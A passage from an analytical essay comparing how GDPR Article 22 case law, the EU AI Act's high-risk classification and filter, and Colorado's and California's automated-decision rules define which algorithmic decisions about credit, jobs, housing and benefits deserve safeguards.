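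Uber says suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent ones, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The company has appealed, so a court may have to rule on both points. The appeal could also show how much weight the judges give to duration, which the Working Party listed as a criterion but has played little part in the CJEU's cases.

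### Sorting jobseekers and taxpayers

Some systems sort people into groups that officials then treat differently, but don't themselves refuse or withdraw anything. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that used information such as age, sex and education to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into high, medium and low groups. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group.

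Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, because counsellors would still make the final decision about each person. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how counsellors treated a jobseeker, and sent the case back to the lower court to establish the facts.

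The decision shows how far SCHUFA reaches beyond credit. A jobseeker in the "low" group has not lost a benefit, and the counsellor can ignore the label. But if counsellors rarely do, someone who might have got a place on a welding course will not get one. The Austrian judges were mainly concerned with how much counsellors would rely on the score. They left open whether missing a training course is a significant effect. It matters a lot to some people and hardly at all to others, and no one can know which jobs the course would have led to.

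Tax authorities also use software to sort people, picking out some tax returns for an official to check and letting the rest through. Advice on Article 22 published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, treats the tax assessment itself as a decision with a legal effect if software alone sets the amount. It treats selection for a check as a decision based on profiling, and the immediate result is that a human looks at the return.

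That does little harm on its own. The official might find nothing wrong, and the taxpayer may never learn that the software picked out their return. But according to the advice, the effect will quickly become significant if the authority automatically stores the result or shares it for other purposes without meaningful human involvement. A "high risk" label from one year's tax return could then lead to a fraud investigation or a delayed benefit payment years later. CK's credit assessment raised a similar concern, because it could follow her from one company to the next.

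### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

While courts were reading Article 22 broadly, the European Commission was trying to loosen it. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to PPC Land, the Commission wanted to turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. The new text would also have explicitly allowed an organisation to leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it.

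This second change mattered more in practice. Under the Working Party's strict reading of the contract exception, an employer with 200 applications for a job has a weak case for letting software reject people, because its staff could read them all. Under the Commission's text, their ability to do so would no longer have ruled out automation.

The Commission's proposal would have kept the wording of the significance threshold, "legal effects" and "similarly significantly affects". PPC Land plausibly suggests that the new text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct, though probably by strengthening Uber's defence. A driver with a blocked account would still have lost income, but Uber could more easily have argued that automatic blocking was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

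European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. Governments also seem to have been unconvinced by the Commission's text. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, began discussing a different version, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

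Some businesses were less pleased with the Council's general retreat from changing the GDPR. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, says the package has taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament did not yet have one, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and notes that every line can change until the institutions reach an agreement. The Commission's text remains the formal proposal, so negotiators could still bring back its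 version of Article 22. Courts will continue to apply the present wording until new wording becomes law.

### What national judges still have to decide

The CJEU has settled that a score can be a decision in its own right, and that a score which nearly always leads a bank to refuse a loan has a significant effect. It has not said how often, at minimum, a score must lead to refusal to have that effect. The judges also used two different tests, whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase from the Wiesbaden court, and whether the score "plays a determining role".

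Suppose three banks buy the same scores from one agency. The first rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The second also looks closely at income and existing debts, and rejects 70. The third rejects 35, only slightly more than the 30 it rejects of every 100 applicants with good scores. The first bank is in the same position as the lenders in SCHUFA, and the third barely uses the score. The second probably draws strongly on it, but a judge could reasonably find that the score does not determine the result. This is also a problem for the agency, because the same calculation could be a prohibited decision when the first bank buys it but not when the third does, and the agency may not know how its customers use the scores.

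National judges also have to decide whether small effects add up, a question central to a Dutch collective action against Uber over how its software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, relies on a preliminary estimate that the foundation bringing the case commissioned from the economic consultancy Oxera. The estimate was that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The UK figures were 66.7% and £5,337.

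These numbers come from one side, and no court has tested them yet. If they are roughly right, it is difficult to judge significance one ride at a time. A driver who makes 2,000 trips a year would lose about €3.75 a trip, which almost nobody would call significant, but €7,508 over the year, which almost everybody would. The court of appeal's 2023 rulings favour using the larger figure, but the CJEU has not ruled on this.

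By the same estimate, about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose money. A court could still find that the pay system significantly affects all drivers, since any of them might have lost thousands of euros, or it could require each driver to show a loss. The first approach is easier to apply in advance and fits the Working Party's view that a decision only needs the potential to affect someone significantly. The second would limit claims to people who lost money, but drivers would again have to prove the effects of a system they could not examine, as in 2021.

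Much may therefore depend on who has to prove how significant a decision's effect is. In SCHUFA, the CJEU repeated that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's basic principles, but it did not say whether this includes showing that a decision is too minor for Article 22. Uber knows how many rides its software offered each driver and what it paid for them. A driver usually knows only their own offers and pay, unless a court has already ordered Uber to hand over the rest.

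## The case for listing high-risk uses in advance, as the EU AI Act does

Under the GDPR, a credit-scoring agency may not know whether Article 22 covers its scores, because the answer depends on how closely each bank follows them. The AI Act avoids this uncertainty by listing high-risk uses in advance. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so a company knows before it develops AI for this purpose that the product will need safeguards.

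Supporters of a list argue that developers need to know early whether a system is high-risk, because many of the Act's requirements affect how they build it. These requirements cover the quality of training data, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider (roughly, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name) must classify the system before putting it on the market. A high-risk system must meet the requirements by then.

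Suppose a start-up trains recruitment software on one employer's past hiring decisions, and a court rules three years later that the software significantly affects applicants. The start-up may have to collect better data, retrain the software and replace it for every customer. This is a good reason to settle in advance which products need carefully chosen data. Deciding in advance matters less for a safeguard such as an appeal, which a company can add after it starts using the software.

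A list also lets legislators, not companies, decide which uses require safeguards. A company selling recruitment software has an interest in concluding that rejected job applicants lose little. Under the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council have already decided that recruitment is high-risk, so the company only has to say whether its product is for recruitment. The company still classifies its own product, but a regulator can check the answer against its marketing materials.

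The European Commission says that classification will have the same effect in every member state and that an exhaustive list spares most AI systems unnecessary burdens, even in sensitive areas. On the first point, two courts in Amsterdam disagreed about whether Uber's systems significantly affected drivers. On the second, employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but software that books rooms for job interviews does not assess anyone and is not on the list.

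### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

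In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone is a safety component, but software that predicts where passengers will be waiting is not, because it serves to make the lift more efficient and its failure only makes people wait longer. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Commission interprets the conformity assessment condition broadly, so the product route may cover more systems than businesses had assumed.

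The other route, in Article 6(2), covers uses listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned |
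| Employment | Recruiting and managing workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a specific entry listed under that area. Matching an entry does not make the system lawful. A police force that buys a high-risk polygraph, for example, still needs permission under other EU or national law to use it.

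### Why intended purpose decides

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act relies on intended purpose because it aims to classify products before anyone buys them, when there are no decisions about real people to examine.

Listing high-risk uses in advance also makes the provider's job manageable. A company selling software to 500 employers can't monitor how each one treats applicants, but it knows what it built the software to do. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so in the European Commission's view it does not by itself take a system off the list.

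Customers can still use a product for something its provider never intended. If an employer buys a program for summarising documents and repurposes it to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must give the employer documentation and technical help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the program into a high-risk system.

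General-purpose products fit this scheme less well. A chatbot that can draft an email can also compare two CVs, even if its developer never intended it for recruitment. The general chapter of the guidelines, also titled *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), treats such a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use.

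The Commission's reading could make many ordinary office assistants high-risk unless their providers rewrite their documentation. It also stretches the definition of intended purpose, because the Act treats the use a provider intends separately from the misuse it can foresee. A provider that has never mentioned recruitment could reasonably argue that the Commission is assigning its product a purpose the product does not have. If a provider disputes this reading, the Court of Justice of the EU may have to decide.

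### Essential services, entry by entry

The area called essential private and public services contains four entries, all narrower than its title suggests, so the list's coverage depends heavily on the individual entries.

The first entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers systems that private companies use for this on an authority's behalf, so a town council can't avoid the rules by outsourcing its benefit decisions. A charity that uses similar software to award its own hardship grants would probably fall outside the entry, because it is acting for itself.

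**Credit.** The second entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The dispute in SCHUFA over whether the agency or the bank makes the decision would matter much less under this entry, because establishing the score is itself on the list. The scoring software must still meet the Act's definition of AI, which some automated systems don't.

The credit entry applies regardless of the amount of money involved. It would cover the Austrian credit check that led a phone company to refuse CK a contract of €10 a month, just as it covers a mortgage check. But if the company had refused her the same contract because AI predicted that she would call its helpline too often, the entry would not apply.

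The entry protects only natural persons, meaning human beings, not companies. The European Commission therefore excludes a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets. It generally counts sole traders as natural persons, but it also excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data.

Suppose a self-employed plumber wants to borrow €20,000 for a van. The bank's software is outside the entry if it looks only at her business accounts, but probably inside if it also looks at how she repays her personal credit card. A refusal would affect her the same way in either case. The Commission also excludes checks on an owner who backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. But the owner may have to repay the loan if the company fails.

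The credit entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Software that freezes a bank account over suspected fraud is therefore not high-risk under this entry, even though it can leave a customer unable to pay the rent. It is unlikely to count as law enforcement either. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, and says the firm is acting on its own behalf, not for the police.

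**Insurance.** The third entry covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It leaves out car insurance, so it would not apply to the British regulator's example of an insurer that bases premiums on drivers' social media posts.

The last entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, decide which ambulance, police or fire crew to send first, or sort emergency patients by urgency. Listing these uses in advance works very well because a mistake can kill someone within minutes, before any appeal is possible, and the effect is clearly significant without a court ruling.

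### How the filter came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no exemption for systems that matched an entry in Annex III. Software that removed duplicate CVs from a recruitment database could have faced the same requirements as software that rejected candidates. The Council and Parliament both wanted to narrow the high-risk category, but they chose different tests.

The Council's version, agreed in December 2022, exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. This mainly tested how much the AI contributed. Parliament's version of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three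 months to object.

The two tests could lead to different results for CK's phone contract. The credit check was decisive, so it was not accessory, and the Council's version would have covered it. Under Parliament's version, the provider could have argued that losing a €10 contract was not a significant harm.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, which became Article 6(3), known as the filter. Its opening words are closer to Parliament's version, since they exempt a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm. But the four conditions that follow are mostly about how little the system contributes, which was the Council's concern. The compromise also replaced Parliament's three-month check with self-classification.

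### The four conditions

A system has to meet only one of the four conditions. The European Commission gives examples of what does and does not qualify:

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
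| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| A preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending how to decide a case |

Software can perform a narrow procedural task while an official assesses a case, as long as it makes no value judgement. In a visa office, for example, it may scan the papers, put them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It may not rank or hide documents in a way that evaluates them, or comment on an applicant's credibility. The Commission would also allow software that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them for correction.

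The second condition requires a person to have already completed the work. The system may then refine the result, but should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. That limit is hard to reconcile with the Commission's example of a system that flags errors. If an official has miscalculated an applicant's income, pointing out the mistake could turn a refused benefit into an approved one. The best reading may be that the software can point out the error but a person has to reconsider the decision.

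The third condition, on patterns in past decisions, allows the software a larger role. One of the Act's examples is a system that checks whether a teacher's marks deviate from the teacher's usual grading pattern. A mark can be changed as a result, but only after a proper human review of both the original assessment and the discrepancy. The software may only compare decisions that people have already made. It can't work out its own criteria from old marks and use them to propose new marks.

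A preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files, comes before the assessment. Whether a task is preparatory depends on how close its output comes to a conclusion about the case. Giving an official the general rules on housing benefit is preparatory, but telling the official that a particular applicant fails the income test is not.

The European Commission reads all four conditions for exemption narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It says a system that meets none of them stays high-risk, even if the provider argues on other grounds that the risk is low. A provider can treat a system that meets any one condition as exempt, even though some risk may remain. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers anticipate.

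### No filter for profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so the test is whether the system evaluates something about a person.

In practice, this means nearly all credit scoring cannot use the filter, because predicting whether someone will repay is an evaluation of that person. The bank's document sorter does not profile the applicant, because it handles their payslips without evaluating them. Customs software that predicts which shipments break import rules does not profile anyone either, as long as it assesses the goods. Grouping people by age or height is also not profiling if no one draws conclusions about them from it.

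Profiling can disqualify a system from the filter even when the people profiled are not those the list mainly protects. The European Commission describes a system that looks for deviations from an employer's earlier recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The search for deviations might have qualified on its own, but the system does not qualify because it profiles the recruiters.

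This bar makes the filter easier to enforce, because a regulator doesn't have to decide how harmful a particular kind of profiling is. It can also catch trivial functions. Suppose recruitment software guesses from a CV which language the candidate would prefer and writes the interview invitation in that language. This arguably predicts a personal preference, so the software might be high-risk even if everything else it does is trivial too.

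### Too broad and too rigid

Critics of a use list say it catches too many harmless systems and can't keep up with new uses. Defenders reply that the filter can exempt harmless systems and the list can be amended to cover new uses.

The filter works well when the software contributes little to a decision. It exempts the duplicate finder and the document sorter, which would have been the hardest cases to defend under the 2021 proposal. But on the Commission's reading, it doesn't help when the software makes an unimportant decision by itself. The provider of a credit check for €10 phone contracts can't use the filter, however little customers stand to lose. To exclude such a check, legislators would have to write a minimum amount into the credit entry.

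Exempting small amounts would have drawbacks too, since a bad credit assessment for a phone contract can later hurt someone's application to rent a home. It would also bring back some of the uncertainty the list was meant to remove.

To keep the list from becoming rigid, the Act requires an annual review of Annex III and lets the Commission add, change or remove entries without a new law. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. It can also use delegated acts to change the conditions under which a system covered by the list is not treated as high-risk.

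Article 7 limits this power by allowing the Commission to add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if it is at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission might be able to add car insurance to essential private services, for example. But if AI began to cause serious harm in an area that none of the eight covers, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. The Commission's power is therefore a convincing answer to concerns about gaps within an area, but a weak one to concerns about harms that nobody foresaw when drafting the list.

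### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
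| Regulated products, Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, says Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 May, but the version in the European Union's Official Journal gives later dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline it postponed.

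The delay came about because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A recruitment company could therefore have known since 2024 that its product was on the list without knowing exactly what it had to do.

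Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after 2 December without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline, so an old one could escape the requirements for as long as its provider doesn't significantly change the design.

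The regulation also narrowed the product route. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Industrial machinery now falls mainly under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the entries in Annex III or the four filter conditions.

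Providers that use the filter still have to register their systems, but they no longer have to submit a short summary of why the system qualifies or name the countries where they offer it. The register will still show which of the four conditions the provider relies on. A rejected job applicant who looks up an employer's software may therefore learn that the provider says it performs a "preparatory task", but not why. The provider must keep its full assessment on file, and national authorities can ask to see it.

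The Commission's guidance has been late as well. The original deadline was February 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended the comment period from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no public sign of one by late November. The final guidelines will not be binding, but before companies decide how to build products for sale after 2 December 2027, they will want to know whether the Commission has changed its reading of the filter.

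## The case for naming consequential decisions, as United States law does

Colorado and California take a position between an open effect test and a list of high-risk systems. Their rules name important areas of life, such as work, housing and credit, and cover only decisions that affect whether people get them. New York City's hiring law does this for work alone.

Defenders say this approach gives more certainty than an effect test. A landlord in Denver doesn't have to work out whether turning down a tenant is as serious as a change in legal status, because Colorado's law names the lease of a home. The approach also covers less than a law that regulates whole systems. An employer in Colorado that uses one program to rank job applicants and book their interviews will normally owe them a notice only for the ranking. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026)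 describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

### Colorado's first law

In May 2024, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The law already covered consequential decisions, but its duties applied to developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that used them. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased outcomes based on race, gender or another protected characteristic.

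Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" and asked legislators to amend it, KYGO reports. They could not agree on the changes, so they postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says criticism came from across the political spectrum. Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back the technology industry.

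Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, claiming that it violated free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state regulation of commerce, according to HR Dive. The US Justice Department joined the case with its own complaint, claiming that the law compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the department's intervention the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

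These objections were mostly about what the law required, not which decisions it covered, but legislators changed both. They passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law over the summer. That law therefore never took effect in practice.

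### What counts as consequential in Colorado

The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one about a person's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for a covered domain", or about the provision of it. There are seven domains:

- education
- employment
- renting or buying a home
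- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits.

A decision about price or other terms also counts if it is likely to seriously limit, delay or effectively deny access. A lender has probably made a consequential decision if its software offers a borrower a rate of 30%, which they can't afford, but probably not if it charges them 9% and a similar borrower 8.5%.

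The law then excludes a long series of activities:

| Type of activity | What the law excludes |
|---|---|
| Routine processes | Scheduling, classroom personalisation, customer service triage, workflow management |
| Promotion and online content | Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search, content moderation |
| Handling information | Summaries without a score or recommendation that influences the decision, narrow procedural tasks |
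| Simple tools | Spreadsheets that need manual analysis and don't use machine learning |
| Security and crime prevention | Cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability, fraud prevention, checks for money laundering and sanctions |
| Academic administration | Routine administration and student support |

Some of these exclusions have limits. Scheduling is exempt only if it doesn't materially influence access to one of the seven domains. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer's software that simply finds a free time for an interview, but it may cover software that schedules some applicants' interviews for dates after the job has been filled. The exclusion for sanctions checks doesn't extend to facial recognition, unless its only purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

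The law also does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. This is more lenient toward developers than the European Commission's draft guidelines, which consider how the provider presents the product as well as any disclaimer.

The list of domains settles some cases that are difficult under the GDPR. Colorado's law probably wouldn't help CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, because phone service isn't one of the seven domains. If a landlord refused her a flat because of the same credit assessment, the law would apply. Both results are easy to predict, but the first leaves people who need a phone to find work without protection.

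The list also makes the law look broader than it is. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the new law makes special arrangements for health care, insurance, credit, education and medical devices. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of it, except when they make decisions about employment. They must still give patients a general notice about advanced technologies and explain AI decisions about financial assistance. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms automatically count as complying with the new law in their insurance business.

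### Safeguards in stages

Colorado's law has a second trigger for its more expensive safeguards: an adverse outcome, defined as a decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" someone's access to an opportunity or service. Offering someone much worse terms than similar people get can also qualify, if the effect is roughly the same as denying or restricting access.

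A lender's software might materially influence decisions on 10,000 loan applications a year. The lender must notify all 10,000 applicants that it uses the technology, but a prominent public notice is enough. If it refuses 2,000 of them, it has 30 days to give each a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role. If 100 then ask for a person to reconsider, the lender must provide a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". On request, it must also tell people how to correct factual errors in their data.

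This seems a sensible way to divide the burden. The lender doesn't have to explain approvals that nobody disputes, and a refused applicant doesn't have to prove that the refusal was significant. The phrase "commercially reasonable" is the weak point, because a lender could argue that reviewing a refusal of a $500 loan would cost more than the loan would earn, although the applicant may need the money badly.

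### The lawsuit and the unfinished rules

Weiser must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify the explanations, corrections and human review. His office filed a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. There was no public sign of final rules by early December.

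The rules also determine when xAI's lawsuit resumes. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case and gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules, under the old law or a replacement, to ask for a preliminary injunction. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January, four weeks after the new law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could still delay the law.

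xAI would need to change its arguments, though. The new law has no duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so there is much less for an equal protection claim to attack. A free speech claim against the required notices would be possible, but that is a different complaint from the one xAI filed in April.

### How California's definition shrank

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, wrote the state's rules under its consumer privacy law. A business that uses automated technology for a "significant decision" must give notice beforehand, let people opt out, and tell them on request how it used the technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal the decision to a human.

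The agency formally proposed the rules in November 2024, and businesses objected strongly. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its authority and encroaching on the work of the legislature and governor. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency published a much narrower draft in May 2025 and adopted it that July without further substantive changes. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

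The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists what changed:

| | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields covered | Finance, housing, education, work, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, work, health care |
| Effect on the person | Included decisions about "access to" these fields | Only providing or denying them |
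| Assigning work | Not limited to employees | Employees only |
| Advertising | Profiling for behavioural advertising was a separate trigger | Not a significant decision |
| Training the technology | Some training uses were a separate trigger | No longer triggers these duties |

Removing the phrase "access to" may matter as much as removing whole fields. A rental website whose software hides some flats from some users affects their access to housing, but arguably doesn't deny anyone a home.

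The agency usually says the changes "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It adds that the narrower definition resembles those used elsewhere, including in the GDPR, and that it may return to the question later. Some of the dropped triggers still apply in other parts of the rules. Alston & Bird notes that a business that systematically observes job applicants or employees must still assess the risks, though this observation no longer triggers the duties on automated decisions.

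### What the narrowing saved

In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its full package of rules would affect 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year, then about $1 billion a year. The May 2025 draft was expected to reduce the first-year cost by $2.25 billion, or 64%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

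The new definition of a significant decision explains only part of this reduction. The agency also lowered its estimate of how long a cybersecurity audit takes, and these annual audits make up 71% of the package's remaining cost. The rules on automated decisions account for 9%, or $448 million over ten years.

The agency now expects that 5,233 businesses will have to follow those rules, 10% of the number affected by the package as a whole, at an average cost of about $8,600 a year each. Coverage fell because the list of decisions is shorter and because the technology must now "substantially replace" human decision-making, but the agency doesn't separate the two effects. It based the 10% figure on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology, so the figure is closer to an informed guess than a count.

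Business groups had disputed the earlier figures too. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cites an analysis that put the losses in jobs and revenue at at least double the agency's estimate. It also argued that discouraging even a small fraction of automated decision-making would cost California tens of billions of dollars a year.

The estimates of benefits are even less useful for judging the definition. The agency expects $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from cybercrime that the audits and risk assessments would prevent. It put no monetary value on letting people challenge a decision to refuse them a flat or a job. Its figures therefore give some idea of what businesses saved when it removed insurance and essential goods from the definition, but no idea of what customers lost.

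### High-impact AI in the federal government

The federal government applies a similar idea to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and completing an impact assessment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

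The memorandum combines this effect test with a list of purposes it presumes to be high-impact. An agency can conclude that a particular system used for a listed purpose doesn't meet the definition. The category is broader than Colorado's in one respect, because it covers physical safety as well as access to things like housing and benefits. Software that controls a dam could qualify without making a decision about any particular person. But the memorandum doesn't regulate how private banks, landlords or employers use AI.

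### Critics who want more protection

The most important protection Colorado dropped is the duty to prevent discrimination. Under the 2024 law, a company selling tenant-screening software would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination before the software rejected anyone. Under the new law, it mainly has to give landlords documentation. Defenders can reply that ordinary discrimination law still applies, and that the new law lets courts divide fault between developer and user and voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else. This is a good answer for tenants who can prove discrimination, but that is hard to do from a single refusal, however clearly explained, because a tenant usually can't see how the software treated everyone else.

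Both states' laws exclude advertising, which leaves a gap. If software shows a job advertisement only to men under 40, a woman of 50 may never apply, so there is no refusal to explain to her. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such blanket exclusion. Even if most advertising is trivial, that doesn't justify excluding advertisements for jobs and homes.

Drivers for ride-hailing apps could also be left unprotected. Colorado's law covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a self-employed driver may have no rights under it if software closes their account. California's rules cover decisions about contractors' opportunities and pay, but they cover the assignment of work only for employees. A self-employed driver there couldn't use the rules to challenge getting fewer rides, although the Amsterdam court of appeal held that Article 22 covered that kind of ride-assignment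 system.

In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called Colorado's draft rules a positive step but told the hearing that many of them would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The limits on enforcement give some grounds for this worry. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

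### Critics who want less regulation

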